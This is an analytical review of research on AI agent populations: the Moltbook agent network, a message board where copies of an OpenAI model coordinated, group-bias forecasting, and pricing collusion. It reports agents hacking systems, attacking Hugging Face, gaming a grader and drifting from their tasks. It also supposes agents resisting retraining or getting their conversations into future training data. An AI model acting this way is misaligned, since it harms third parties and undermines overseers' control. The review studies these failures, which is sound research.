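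The shard account fits the agents' uneven scruples particularly well. Ordinary safety training may well cover contacting a stranger under false pretences, which is a familiar kind of wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's systems through many technical steps, with encouragement from peers, may activate the same caution only weakly. That could explain why an agent willing to hack would object to a deceptive email. The account can also explain collaboration as a tendency that OpenAI's multi-agent training strengthened and messages from peers then activated. However, nobody identified these tendencies beforehand, and the account could have explained the opposite pattern of objections almost as easily.

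The optimizer account explains why the agents persisted. If they were searching for actions that would earn a passing score, the board, the experiments and the attack were all means to that end, given what they believed about the grader. Their willingness to help is harder to interpret. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to run an experiment whose results would arrive after its run ended. An agent that cared equally about every copy's score would have risked a good chance of passing if the benefit to the others was large enough. The agents' behaviour falls between these two, which is consistent with either a small positive $w$ or a mixture of separate habits.

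Some agents also seem to have drifted from their original goal. One wrote that its task had been an exploit challenge but it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. An optimizer could do this if it expected the group's progress to eventually improve its score. On the other two accounts, the agent might have taken on the role of a group member or responded to its peers' requests.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by recreating the board in a secure simulation and giving the agents convincing evidence that the grader checks only the flag. Agents that wanted a passing score for themselves should submit the flag and stop. Agents that cared about every copy's score might tell the others first. If agents believed the evidence but continued the group's projects anyway, the role or habits that the board had brought out would better explain their behaviour. OpenAI has locked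 away the internal model that made up most of the group, but researchers could run the test with GPT-5.6 Sol.

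## Moltbook: a large population with disputed signs of social behaviour

Most of the agents on the July 2026 message board were copies of one model, and most were stuck on similar problems. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, had far more members but gave them no common task. This makes it a useful test of the idea that interaction among many agents is enough to produce new collective behaviour. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this idea in *Conversable Complexity*. They call a single language model a static artefact, and argue that adaptation, coordination and shared norms can emerge when many models interact. They consider populations most promising when the members have lasting memory, shared tools and the freedom to act unprompted.

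### How an agent posts and what it remembers

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topical communities called *submolts*, comment on each other's posts and vote on them, while humans are only supposed to read. The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks for its owner. Owners choose the model, so the population includes versions of Claude, GPT and open models.

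OpenClaw wakes an agent on a timer, called its *heartbeat*. For Moltbook, the interval is at least four hours. The agent reads what is new, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant until the next heartbeat. It can reply sooner if another agent mentions it.

Between visits, the agent's memory consists of text files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists three main ones, SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, which set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules and provide continuity between sessions. Moltbook supplies another file, SKILL.md, with suggestions such as "share something you helped your human with today". An agent's context therefore contains its owner's instructions and the site's suggestions before it reads any posts. A peer's post can affect later visits only if the agent saves something from it or sees it again.

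### How many agents there were

Far fewer agents took part than were registered. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and discovered that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents. Nothing stopped an owner from registering agents in a loop. The table compares the registrations with counts of active agents, two of them from *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) and *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026).

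| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents at the time of the Wiz discovery | 1.5 million |
| Human accounts behind them | about 17,000 |
| Agents that had published a post by 8 February (Li and colleagues) | 38,830 |
| Agents with at least five posts by 10 February (Ning Li) | 9,838 |
| Active agents by 20 February (Yee and Koh) | 90,704 |

Later in February, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the homepage advertised more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts, or nearly two registered agents per post.

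### The first claims

Within three days of the launch, agents had discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and moulting, and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Some appeared to be inventing a language that humans couldn't read. A page from Liverpool Hope University describes the religions as "emergent narrative structures arising from collective agent interaction", and also lists "cryptographic evasion" of human observers as a new phenomenon. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

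Some of the evidence was false. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. The news outlet 404 Media found that the site's open database let humans post as any agent. But tens of thousands of agents did read and answer each other's posts, so how they affected each other is still an open question.

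### Mutual influence and parallel behaviour

Agents can behave alike without affecting each other. Let $y_i$ be something that agent $i$ writes on a later visit, $m_i$ its model, $s_i$ its instructions from its owner and the site, $z$ outside events such as news, and $r_i$ the peers' messages it has read. The agent's behaviour is merely *parallel* to its peers' if

$$P(y_i \mid m_i, s_i, z, r_i) = P(y_i \mid m_i, s_i, z).$$

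If the two sides differ, its peers have influenced it, and the influence is *mutual* if it has also influenced them. If the two sides are equal, a theory of single models may be enough, provided it takes the prompts into account.

Similarity between neighbouring agents doesn't show whether they influence each other. Suppose agents in a philosophy submolt devote 40% of their posts to consciousness because their owners gave them philosophical personalities, while agents in a coding submolt devote 5%. The agents surrounded by posts about consciousness will then devote eight times as large a share of their own posts to it, even if no agent ever reads a post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) has the same problem. It found that Moltbook shares many statistical regularities with human communities, but those regularities don't show whether the agents influenced each other.

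Controlling for the model is also difficult because the public archive of Moltbook posts doesn't record which model wrote each post, as Yee and Koh point out. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing each agent with its own earlier behaviour, as long as the owner didn't change the model or instructions in between.

### Separating human prompts from the heartbeat

Ning Li tried to identify human steering from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post will disrupt that schedule. His measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. He counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced. The data covered 14 days, 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents, but only 9,838 agents had the five or more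 posts needed to classify them. He classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

These percentages depend on the doubtful assumption that autonomous agents post at regular intervals. *Autoreflection* (2026) objects that agents can choose not to post when they wake, and that mentions, software errors or a closed laptop can also disturb the rhythm. If an agent posts at each heartbeat with probability $p$, its coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{1-p}$, so it counts as autonomous only if $p$ is above 75%. An agent that posts every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap in 20 intervals, has a coefficient above 1.5 and counts as human-influenced.

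Regular timing doesn't rule out human control either, since an owner can write an advertisement into the instructions and let the heartbeat publish it. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the busiest account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, which is too frequent for either a four-hour heartbeat or a person typing. The timing measure is therefore better at detecting interruptions than at identifying who decided what an agent would say.

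Ning Li uses a shutdown of the site to validate the measure. After the security breach, owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But the paper also says that heartbeat-driven agents returned before human operators did. It gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, although its stated start and end times are 68 hours apart. Li and colleagues recorded about 164,000 interactions dated 2 February, when the site was supposedly still offline. The site may have reopened a day earlier than the paper says, so the six hours Ning Li analysed may not have been the first after it reopened.

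The paper's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. Three began with irregular accounts and one with an account in the middle range. The paper could not classify the timing of the other two originators. Since only 15.3% of classified accounts were autonomous, four originators picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time ($0.847^4 = 0.51$).

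All six themes also became less common after the shutdown. Hostility to humans fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. Ning Li takes the drop as a sign that the hostility had depended on human effort, but a passing fashion among agents would also fade. Talk of "my human", which the site's SKILL.md encouraged, fell from 17.2% to 4.4%.

The evidence of mass manipulation is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the main dataset, nearly all on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Counting those comments as social activity would mostly measure the output of a script.

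### Whether agents changed after reading each other

Li and colleagues tested for influence most directly. Their data ran to 8 February and contained 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments. They converted each post into an embedding and compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. If $S_{\text{before}}$ and $S_{\text{after}}$ are the average similarities between that post and the agent's own posts in windows of, for example, 20 on either side, then

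$$\Delta = S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}$$

should be positive if the agent moved towards what it had read. To allow for topics that were popular on the day, they repeated the calculation with random posts that the agent hadn't commented on. The values of $\Delta$ centred on zero and largely overlapped with those for the random posts.

They found no response to votes either. For each run of ten posts by an agent, they compared its next ten with the most and least popular posts in the run. Agents moved no closer to their popular posts than in a comparison where the researchers shuffled the scores. Over longer periods, individual agents' topics shifted modestly and in no common direction, and the busiest agents' topics shifted least.

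These results are evidence against a lasting change in what agents post about, at least in the first 12 days. They don't show that agents ignored each other completely, because the test covers only an agent's own later posts, and agents can also respond to a post in comments. An agent that reads hundreds of posts might also take a little from each, which a comparison with any single post would miss. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of all the comments, so if they also published enough posts to be included, automated spam could have strongly affected the average.

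Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*, which analysed a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, converge on the norms of particular communities and enforce those norms on others. The teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Votes could make an agent post more often without changing what it posts about, and an agent could adopt a submolt's style while that submolt's posts are in its context, then lose it on the next visit.

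Selection could also explain convergence within a community, because owners may send agents to submolts that already suit their instructions. Following the same agent across several submolts would help distinguish selection from peer influence. If the agent's style changes with the posts it reads, it is responding to its peers, although the response might last only as long as the context.

Most conversations were too short for tone to build up gradually, as it does when two copies of Claude talk for 30 turns. Ning Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. An agent that wakes every few hours to a feed of new posts has little chance to find an agent it has already talked to, so the site's design may explain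 much of the difference.

### Phrases and requests that seemed to spread

Yee and Koh found 10,323 *cascades*, in which a phrase appeared in one agent's post and later in others'. But a phrase could be as short as two words, and copies of a model will often choose the same two words independently. Yee and Koh's two statistical models also give conflicting results on repeated exposure. In one, the chance that an agent adopts a phrase rises with the first few exposures, while in the other each further exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption.

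A stricter search found almost no spread between agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched data up to 18 March for posts containing requests to copy them. It first removed posts about mbc-20, a token that a spam campaign had promoted. This cut the total from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. One or a few agents had written most of the copies in each of the several remaining clusters that at first looked contagious, and new copies stopped appearing soon after those agents stopped posting.

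*MoltGraph* (2026) argues that comments do steer other agents. In one submolt, 97% of comments by three particular accounts were followed by comments from other agents on the same post. But a busy thread will usually receive more comments whatever the last one said, so showing influence requires a comparison with similar threads where those accounts didn't comment.

### Roles and joint work

Yee and Koh also looked for specialised roles among their 90,704 agents. They grouped agents by their position in the network of replies and mentions, and 93.5% fell into a single group with little activity. Another 4.9% were active contributors and 1.5% connected different parts of the network, leaving 78 agents in the other three groups. These categories mostly describe how much an agent interacted and with whom, so they don't show that agents divided up a common job. An agent's owner could also have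 assigned it a role in SOUL.md.

To study joint work, the researchers searched 60,045 technical threads for discussions that had at least three agents and five comments and lasted at least half an hour. They found 164 and counted 11 (6.7%) as successes. Similar threads with only one agent scored 0.88 standard deviations better on average.

The success score is a weak measure of cooperation. It gives 30% of its points for including code, 20% for tests, 20% for valid syntax and 30% for the quality of the comments, judged by their length and tone. A thread needs half the points to count as a success, so one that solves a problem without code must fail. Yee and Koh also note that groups may have attracted harder problems. *Governance by Design* (2026) interprets a 6.7% success rate on Moltbook as detectable but not robust coordination. Even this may overstate the coordination, since the score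 doesn't check whether any agent built on another's work.

### Memory, goals and feedback

Moltbook had several of the features that Najarro and colleagues consider important. Its agents could act on a timer, save notes and use tools. But they lacked a common record that they actually consulted. When Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts, only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The site stored everything, but little of it seems to have entered an agent's context when the agent needed it.

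The agents also had no shared goal. Most had other work as assistants or coding agents, and their owners wanted different things from them. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares OpenAI's agents with people in a disaster, who improvise ways to communicate when their usual channels fail. Moltbook's agents had a channel from the start, but nothing required them to coordinate. Votes and comments provided feedback, but a vote matters only if the agent reads it and has some reason to care.

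The simulator account explains the most striking posts without any collective process. A forum for AI agents, read by curious humans, resembles much science fiction, and a predictor asked to contribute might well write about machine consciousness or secret languages. Two copies of Claude given almost no instructions also reliably talked about consciousness. On the shard account, a post triggers a trained habit of replying, and an agent can have that habit without also having a habit of remembering the author. On the optimizer account, agents whose owners gave them unrelated goals would cooperate little. All three accounts fit the weak signs of influence, so Moltbook provides little evidence for choosing between them.

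A private copy of the site would allow a much better test. Researchers could give thousands of instances realistic owner files and the site's SKILL.md, then show each instance an empty feed, its peers' posts or unrelated posts. If the instances with empty feeds founded religions about as often as the others, social influence would not be needed to explain the religions. The researchers could then test whether peers have a lasting effect by giving every instance the same feed on a later visit and checking whether those that had read different posts still wrote differently.

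## What the cases share, and whether a theory of one model can be extended to them

The six cases differ in what connects the instances, whether they run the same model, and whether their interests conflict.

| Case | Link between instances | Models | Conflicting interests | What had to be known beyond a single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes | Similar training, no messages | Different | No | Every model's answer to every question |
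| Drift | Conversation, or training on another model's output | Mostly copies | No | How strongly replies build on each other, and whether the models share starting weights |
| Collective bias | Memory of past encounters, or a list of others' opinions | Copies | No | Responses to each possible memory, group size, who meets whom |
| Pricing | A market | Copies and mixtures | Partly | Number of rivals, what price information they see, how they react to price cuts |
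| July message board | A shared message board | 95% one model | Partly | Who made contact first, budgets, the rules agents made up |
| Moltbook | A platform's feed | Mixed | Mostly unrelated goals | Owners' instructions, what agents saved, which posts humans had scripted |

Some of the information in the last column is about the models, and a more thorough test of one instance could have found it. The rest is about the arrangement, such as who read what. Researchers take four main positions on whether the two kinds of information can simply be combined.

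### A missing calculation

The simplest position is that populations need no theory of their own. A copy of a model runs the same policy alone or in a group, and other agents can affect it only through its context. Anyone who knew the policy for every context, the interaction rule and the starting state could simulate the group many times and estimate the probability of any outcome. On this view, tests of a model in isolation mislead because they cover too few contexts.

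The naming game supports this, because researchers traced the groups' bias to how single agents respond to mixed memories. Simulations built from such responses also closely matched real games.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, ran a similar experiment on a task closer to real work. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B acted as security analysts. Each received the same alert about a data transfer and decided whether to escalate it to a human or dismiss it. As in the naming game, they met in random pairs, remembered their last five encounters and earned points for matching their partner's choice.

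Two of the alerts differ only in one minor record. In alert A the record is missing. In alert B it arrived late and matches the others, so there is slightly more reason to dismiss B. When tested alone, the model was instead more likely to dismiss A (probability 0.388) than B (0.345). In groups, agents dismissed B more often than A, as the evidence warrants, and the gap was much larger (about 54% against 26%).

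The isolated gap almost disappears when the prompt lists "dismiss" first, but answer order doesn't explain the reversal. With the answer order and sampling settings that the groups used, the isolated probabilities are about 0.36 for A and 0.25 for B, which is still the opposite of the order seen in the groups. The interaction rule also matters. When agents could read each other's one-sentence reasons as well as their choices, dismissals of A rose to about 43%, and the gap between the alerts almost closed.

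### Forecasts from group records and from isolated tests

Magistrali and Shani wanted to predict how a group would react if some of its members always chose to dismiss. They first looked at the records of ordinary groups, where no agent had a fixed choice. Let $g(d)$ be the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when $d$ of the five partners it remembers did so. For alert A, the records gave these values:

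| Remembered dismissals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of dismissing | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

If every agent dismisses with probability $m$, the number of dismissals in a memory roughly follows a binomial distribution. The group is then in balance when

$$m=\sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\,m^d(1-m)^{5-d}\,g(d).$$

With the values in the table, the only solution is about 0.245, close to the 26% observed. This agreement doesn't test the method, because $g$ came from the same kind of group.

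The real test came when Magistrali and Shani replaced $k$ of the 12 agents with ones that always dismissed. An agent then meets a dismissal with probability of about $\big(k+(12-k)m\big)/12$, which takes the place of $m$ on the right-hand side of the equation. For alert B, they fixed these forecasts before running the groups:

| Agents that always dismissed | Forecast for the others | Measured |
|---|---|---|
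| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

All three forecasts were within 0.01, which is slightly less impressive than it looks because the researchers had already seen results for one, three and six such agents when they chose the type of formula. Two errors also partly cancelled out, since agents dismissed more often than $g$ predicted for a given memory, but memories full of dismissals were rarer than the formula assumed. In later tests with groups of up to 48, the forecasts for groups with fixed agents were 0.025 to 0.033 too high.

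Forecasts from isolated tests did much worse for alert B. The researchers gave a single agent made-up histories that varied the number and order of dismissals and the agent's own past choices, then used its answers to simulate a group. For a group with no fixed agents, the forecast was 0.18 too high. The same method came close for an alert that an explicit rule forbade agents to dismiss, but that alert was easy to predict because agents dismissed it only about 1% of the time.

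An agent has the same policy in a group as it does alone, so the error of 0.18 must come from the invented histories, the way the forecast summarised them or the conditions of the test. Supporters of the first position can fairly call this a measurement problem. But it also means that an accurate forecast may require running a group first.

### One formula for 10,000 groups

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case that group behaviour follows from simple rules for individual agents. They ran over 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, which discussed either maths problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona or expertise. A fixed network determined whose messages each agent received and whether each sender was labelled friendly or unfriendly. In every round, agents sent their current answer with one supporting reason,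 then reconsidered their answer.

El and colleagues describe all these groups with one rule, which can be written as

$$P(s_i=+1)=\sigma\Big(a\sum_{\text{friendly } j}s_j+b\sum_{\text{unfriendly } j}s_j+g_i\Big).$$

Here $s_j$ is agent $j$'s current answer, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. $g_i$ is agent $i$'s own leaning, which depends on its persona and the question. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly friendly and unfriendly messages pull the agent towards the sender's answer. For GPT-4o-mini on maths problems, $a$ was 3.03 and $b$ was 0.18, so messages from unfriendly senders had little effect. In all four models $a$ was larger than $b$, which helps explain why groups tended towards consensus instead of splitting into two camps.

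The researchers scored predictions so that always guessing "no change" would get 50%. On new questions, the rule scored 75–86% when predicting the next round and 61–77% when predicting all eight rounds from the first answers. A version without messages scored close to 50% for three of the four models. In a mixed group of 32 GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 32 DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, the rule scored about 80% for the next round.

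El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, question and network, and the runs often differed in whether the initial majority survived, weakened or switched. This variation is consistent with the first position, which is a claim only about probabilities. Over many groups, the rule's predicted shares of each type of outcome were off by about 3 percentage points for maths problems and 5 for political statements.

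However, $a$ and $b$ come from observing groups. They could not have come from any of the three single-model accounts or from testing an agent that received no messages. The rule also excludes the content of messages, and it assumes that agents remember only the latest round and that the network never changes. It therefore leaves out most of what happened on the July message board.

### Instances, weights and personas

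The second position is that a "theory of one model" is ambiguous because it is unclear what counts as one model. This question rarely comes up for people, who normally have one body, one memory and one set of motives. Plants are a better comparison. In Utah, about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks grow from a single root system, and they could be counted as thousands of trees or as one organism.

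With a language model, the individual could likewise be the instance, the weights or the persona. Developers might recreate a persona in a later model by training that model on old conversations. If a system tries to protect itself, its behavior may depend on what it identifies with. A system that identifies with its weights might resist retraining. One that identifies with its persona might accept new weights but try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. One that identifies with all its copies might sacrifice an instance for the others.

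The best argument for this position is that a goal has to belong to someone. This is a problem for the optimizer account when an objective refers to "me", because the word refers to something different in each copy. It is also a problem for game theory, because if two copies are really one player, there is no real contest between them.

Models don't seem to have a settled view of what they are. In recent experiments, telling a model to identify with a different unit could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, found that models with contradictory self-descriptions can prefer to keep them even when offered a coherent alternative. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it may fade as models get better at noticing contradictions.

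The same problem arises in practice in law. According to *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, what looks like one agent is often several instances of different models, which makes it hard to establish which AI caused a harm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose treating personhood as a bundle of obligations that society can assign where it needs accountability, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. Under this approach, the unit treated as a person could vary with the purpose.

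The cases support this flexible view, because the useful unit differs among them. In a vote, repeated runs of one model count as roughly one voter, and even nine different models may count as only about two. The hidden transfer of traits depends on whether two models started from the same weights. In the naming game, the useful unit is the instance, because each instance has its own memory.

But choosing a different unit doesn't by itself change any prediction about what a group will do. If someone knows the probability of every joint outcome, those probabilities stay the same whether they call the group one agent or a thousand. The choice of unit affects predictions only when it gives us information about the policy. It can do this because an instance's context may include claims about what the instance is. A copy told that it is part of a larger self may behave differently, and researchers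 can measure that like any other effect of a prompt.

### Personas that depend on their company

Role theory, a framework in social psychology, explains much of people's behaviour by the roles they occupy. The same person may be confrontational at work and patient at home. Roles also tend to be hard to leave. Classmates may still expect a fight from a school bully who has been kind for a week, even though the same child is considerate on a sports team with different children.

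Supporters of the third position apply this to language models. A safety test shows how a model behaves while it exhibits a certain persona, usually the Assistant. If the persona depends on who else is present, the test result does too. In a population, the others are models whose personas may also be shifting, so the group could gradually move into conditions that no one tested. Developers could prevent this by resetting agents often or holding them to a fixed persona, but would lose many of the benefits of a team whose members adapt to each other. It might be better to arrange incentives so that agents settle into safe roles, although people have had limited success doing this in their own institutions.

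In this view, as in the first, isolated tests cover the wrong contexts. The added claim is that the feature of the context that matters is the agent's role. If role explains most of an agent's behaviour, researchers could measure how each role affects behaviour and how a group causes its members to change roles, instead of needing the agent's response to every possible transcript. This would make the calculation much easier.

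The July message board, which had organisers, recruiters and volunteers, is the best evidence that agents took on roles. But budgets partly explain who did what, since having a large budget left made an agent a natural coordinator, whatever its persona.

Other evidence limits this claim. On Moltbook, agents' posts didn't become measurably more similar to the posts they had commented on. In Magistrali and Shani's test with an explicit rule, half the agents were fixed to always dismiss the alert, but the others almost always followed the rule. They dismissed the alert 1.1% of the time, the same as when no agent had a fixed choice, and 4.9% of the time when the fixed agents also gave reasons. This shows that social pressure doesn't automatically override a clear rule, although the test used a small model and a simple task, so a clear rule may not always be enough.

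The argument also depends on how closely models resemble people. Models learn from human text, so they may well reproduce human roles, but a copy can start each session with no reputation to live up to. Lock-in requires some record of past behaviour. The agents on the message board had one because they kept their names and could read old messages, but most agents on Moltbook seem to have had little memory of whom they had met.

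### Failures that need more than one agent

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, defend the fourth position, that groups of agents have risks that safety work on single models won't necessarily reduce. They sort the failures by what the agents want and what the people responsible for the system intended:

- **Miscoordination.** Agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate.
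- **Conflict.** Agents have different goals and fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate in a competitive setting, such as a market, where nobody wants them to.

They add seven factors that can lead to these failures, including private information, network effects and feedback between systems that adapt to each other.

Their clearest argument is that aligning each agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. It doesn't prevent collusion either. In the two-seller market, two agents that keep prices at the monopoly level earn their owners about 50% more than they would at competitive prices. Each agent does what its owner asked and would pass a test of loyalty to that owner, while customers pay higher prices.

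Hammond and colleagues also argue that errors acceptable in one agent can compound in a network, and that groups could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no individual member has. The message board partly supports the claim about abilities, since the group probably reached some milestones that one agent couldn't have reached. It supports the claim about goals less, since the attackers' most common aim was to learn about the scorer, which each could have had on its own.

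The three failure modes fit some cases better than others. Pricing is a clear case of collusion. On the July message board, agents cooperated in unwanted ways and also miscoordinated, for example by overwriting each other's work, but they weren't competing in a market or any other contest. Shared mistakes don't involve cooperation, so Hammond and colleagues cover them under network effects. Collective bias fits least well. In the naming game, the agents had compatible goals and coordinated successfully, yet could still settle on a word that most of them wouldn't have chosen first.

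A supporter of the first position could accept nearly all of this. Collusion may be impossible with one agent, but its probability still follows from the agents' policies and the market's rules. The fourth position is therefore stronger as a claim about what to test and fix than as a claim about prediction. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing models alongside other agents and checking how well such tests match real deployments. A developer can use their classification to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely any of the failures is.

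### Measuring the contexts that groups create

Whether populations need a theory of their own depends partly on whether anyone can measure the policies that matter. Testing every context is possible only in very small games. The naming game with two words has 1,365 possible memories. With ten letters, each encounter can leave 100 different records, so there are

$$1+100+100^2+100^3+100^4+100^5 = 10{,}101{,}010{,}101$$

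possible memories. If agents can also write a sentence, there are far too many to count.

Researchers therefore have to summarise, for example by counting dismissals and ignoring everything else. Which summaries are safe is as much a theoretical question as a practical one. For alert B, the count worked well when agents saw only each other's choices. When they could also read each other's reasons, dismissals were below the forecasts in a set of 20-round tests and hardly rose as the number of fixed agents increased. The formula could not represent the content of those reasons.

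Records of ordinary group behaviour can also contain too few examples of the situations a forecast needs to cover. Because ordinary groups seldom dismissed alert A, the records contained only 11 decisions by agents that remembered five dismissals. When Magistrali and Shani added six agents that always dismissed it, such memories became much more common. The other agents then dismissed A about 58% of the time after five rounds and 60% after thirty, while the forecasts were 43% and 48%. These errors are more than ten times as large as those in the best tests with alert B.

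Tipping points raise the same problem. In these experiments, groups returned roughly to their old behaviour after the fixed agents were gone, unlike the groups in the conformity experiments that kept their new opinion. As with the conformity formula, a second stable state is possible only if agents' responses rise steeply enough with the number of dismissals they remember. For alert B, the fitted curve was just gentle enough to rule out a second state at the sampling setting used. Recalculating the curve for less random sampling makes it too steep to rule one out, although nobody ran groups at those settings. Data that never reach the steep part of a curve can't reveal it. Magistrali and Shani confirmed this with an invented population that had two stable states, where data that missed the steep part gave a flat forecast.

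Still, even a few records can be useful. With three recorded groups instead of twelve, the typical error in the three main tests for alert B rose only from about 0.006 to 0.013. Some real deployments provide records too. For example, OpenAI's agents had already exchanged messages before July. Someone with records of those messages might have predicted that agents would start another board, but probably not that it would lead to an attack on Hugging Face.

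### Agents that change the interaction rule

Both forecasting studies kept the interaction rule fixed. The agents on the July message board partly made their own rules, so the first position might seem not to apply to them.

Formally, the rule doesn't change. Everything the agents built within the software service's limits consisted of their own outputs, and a simulation could include the board's full contents in the group's state. Creating an inbox or following an organiser would then be an ordinary action with some probability in each context.

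In practice, nobody could have listed those actions in advance. In El and colleagues' groups, an agent picks one of two answers, and its neighbours are always the same. On the board, an agent could invent personal inboxes or a system of signatures, and each invention changed which messages other agents read next. A simulation would also have to include actions that almost no agent takes, such as the first call for help, because one agent in thousands is enough to start a board.

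Agents on Moltbook could choose what to answer and whom to follow, but they mostly replied once to new posts and moved on, so their choices did little to change who influenced whom. Being able to change the interaction rule seems to matter only when agents have a reason to do so, as they did on the message board.

This gives the fourth position some practical support. When agents reorganise themselves, researchers may learn more by looking for patterns in how groups reorganise than by measuring single policies in ever more detail. But so far they have only one well-documented case of this size, and it involved mostly one model.

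### Whether copies act as one agent

The evidence so far suggests that copies of a model are alike in many ways but are not a single agent. If they acted as one, a theory of one model would extend to them easily, because the group would be a bigger version of its members.

Copies of a model certainly make similar choices, but that doesn't mean they act jointly. If copies acted as one agent pursuing their total profit, single-model markets in the four-seller pricing experiments should have been clearly more profitable than mixed ones, and they weren't. The prompt didn't identify the agents' rivals, though, so the agents may not have known they were playing against copies.

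On the message board, agents helped each other somewhat to their own disadvantage, but they also vetoed each other's plans and used arguments to recruit volunteers. A single agent with many bodies wouldn't need to persuade itself, except perhaps to share information that only some of its parts had.

Training could change this. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes sharing a model from sharing a reward. Suppose two instances of a model each solve part of a maths problem, and training rewards both only if the combined solution is right. They have separate contexts, but training favours whatever helps the pair. Training could do the same for two different models that take turns writing one answer. But copies whose rewards depend on beating each other would learn to compete, even with identical weights.

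How much copies act together may therefore depend more on how developers reward them than on their shared weights. OpenAI already trains its leading models to divide work among several agents. If that training rewards the team's result, later copies may behave more like one agent than those on the July board did, and tests of how today's copies cooperate could soon be outdated.
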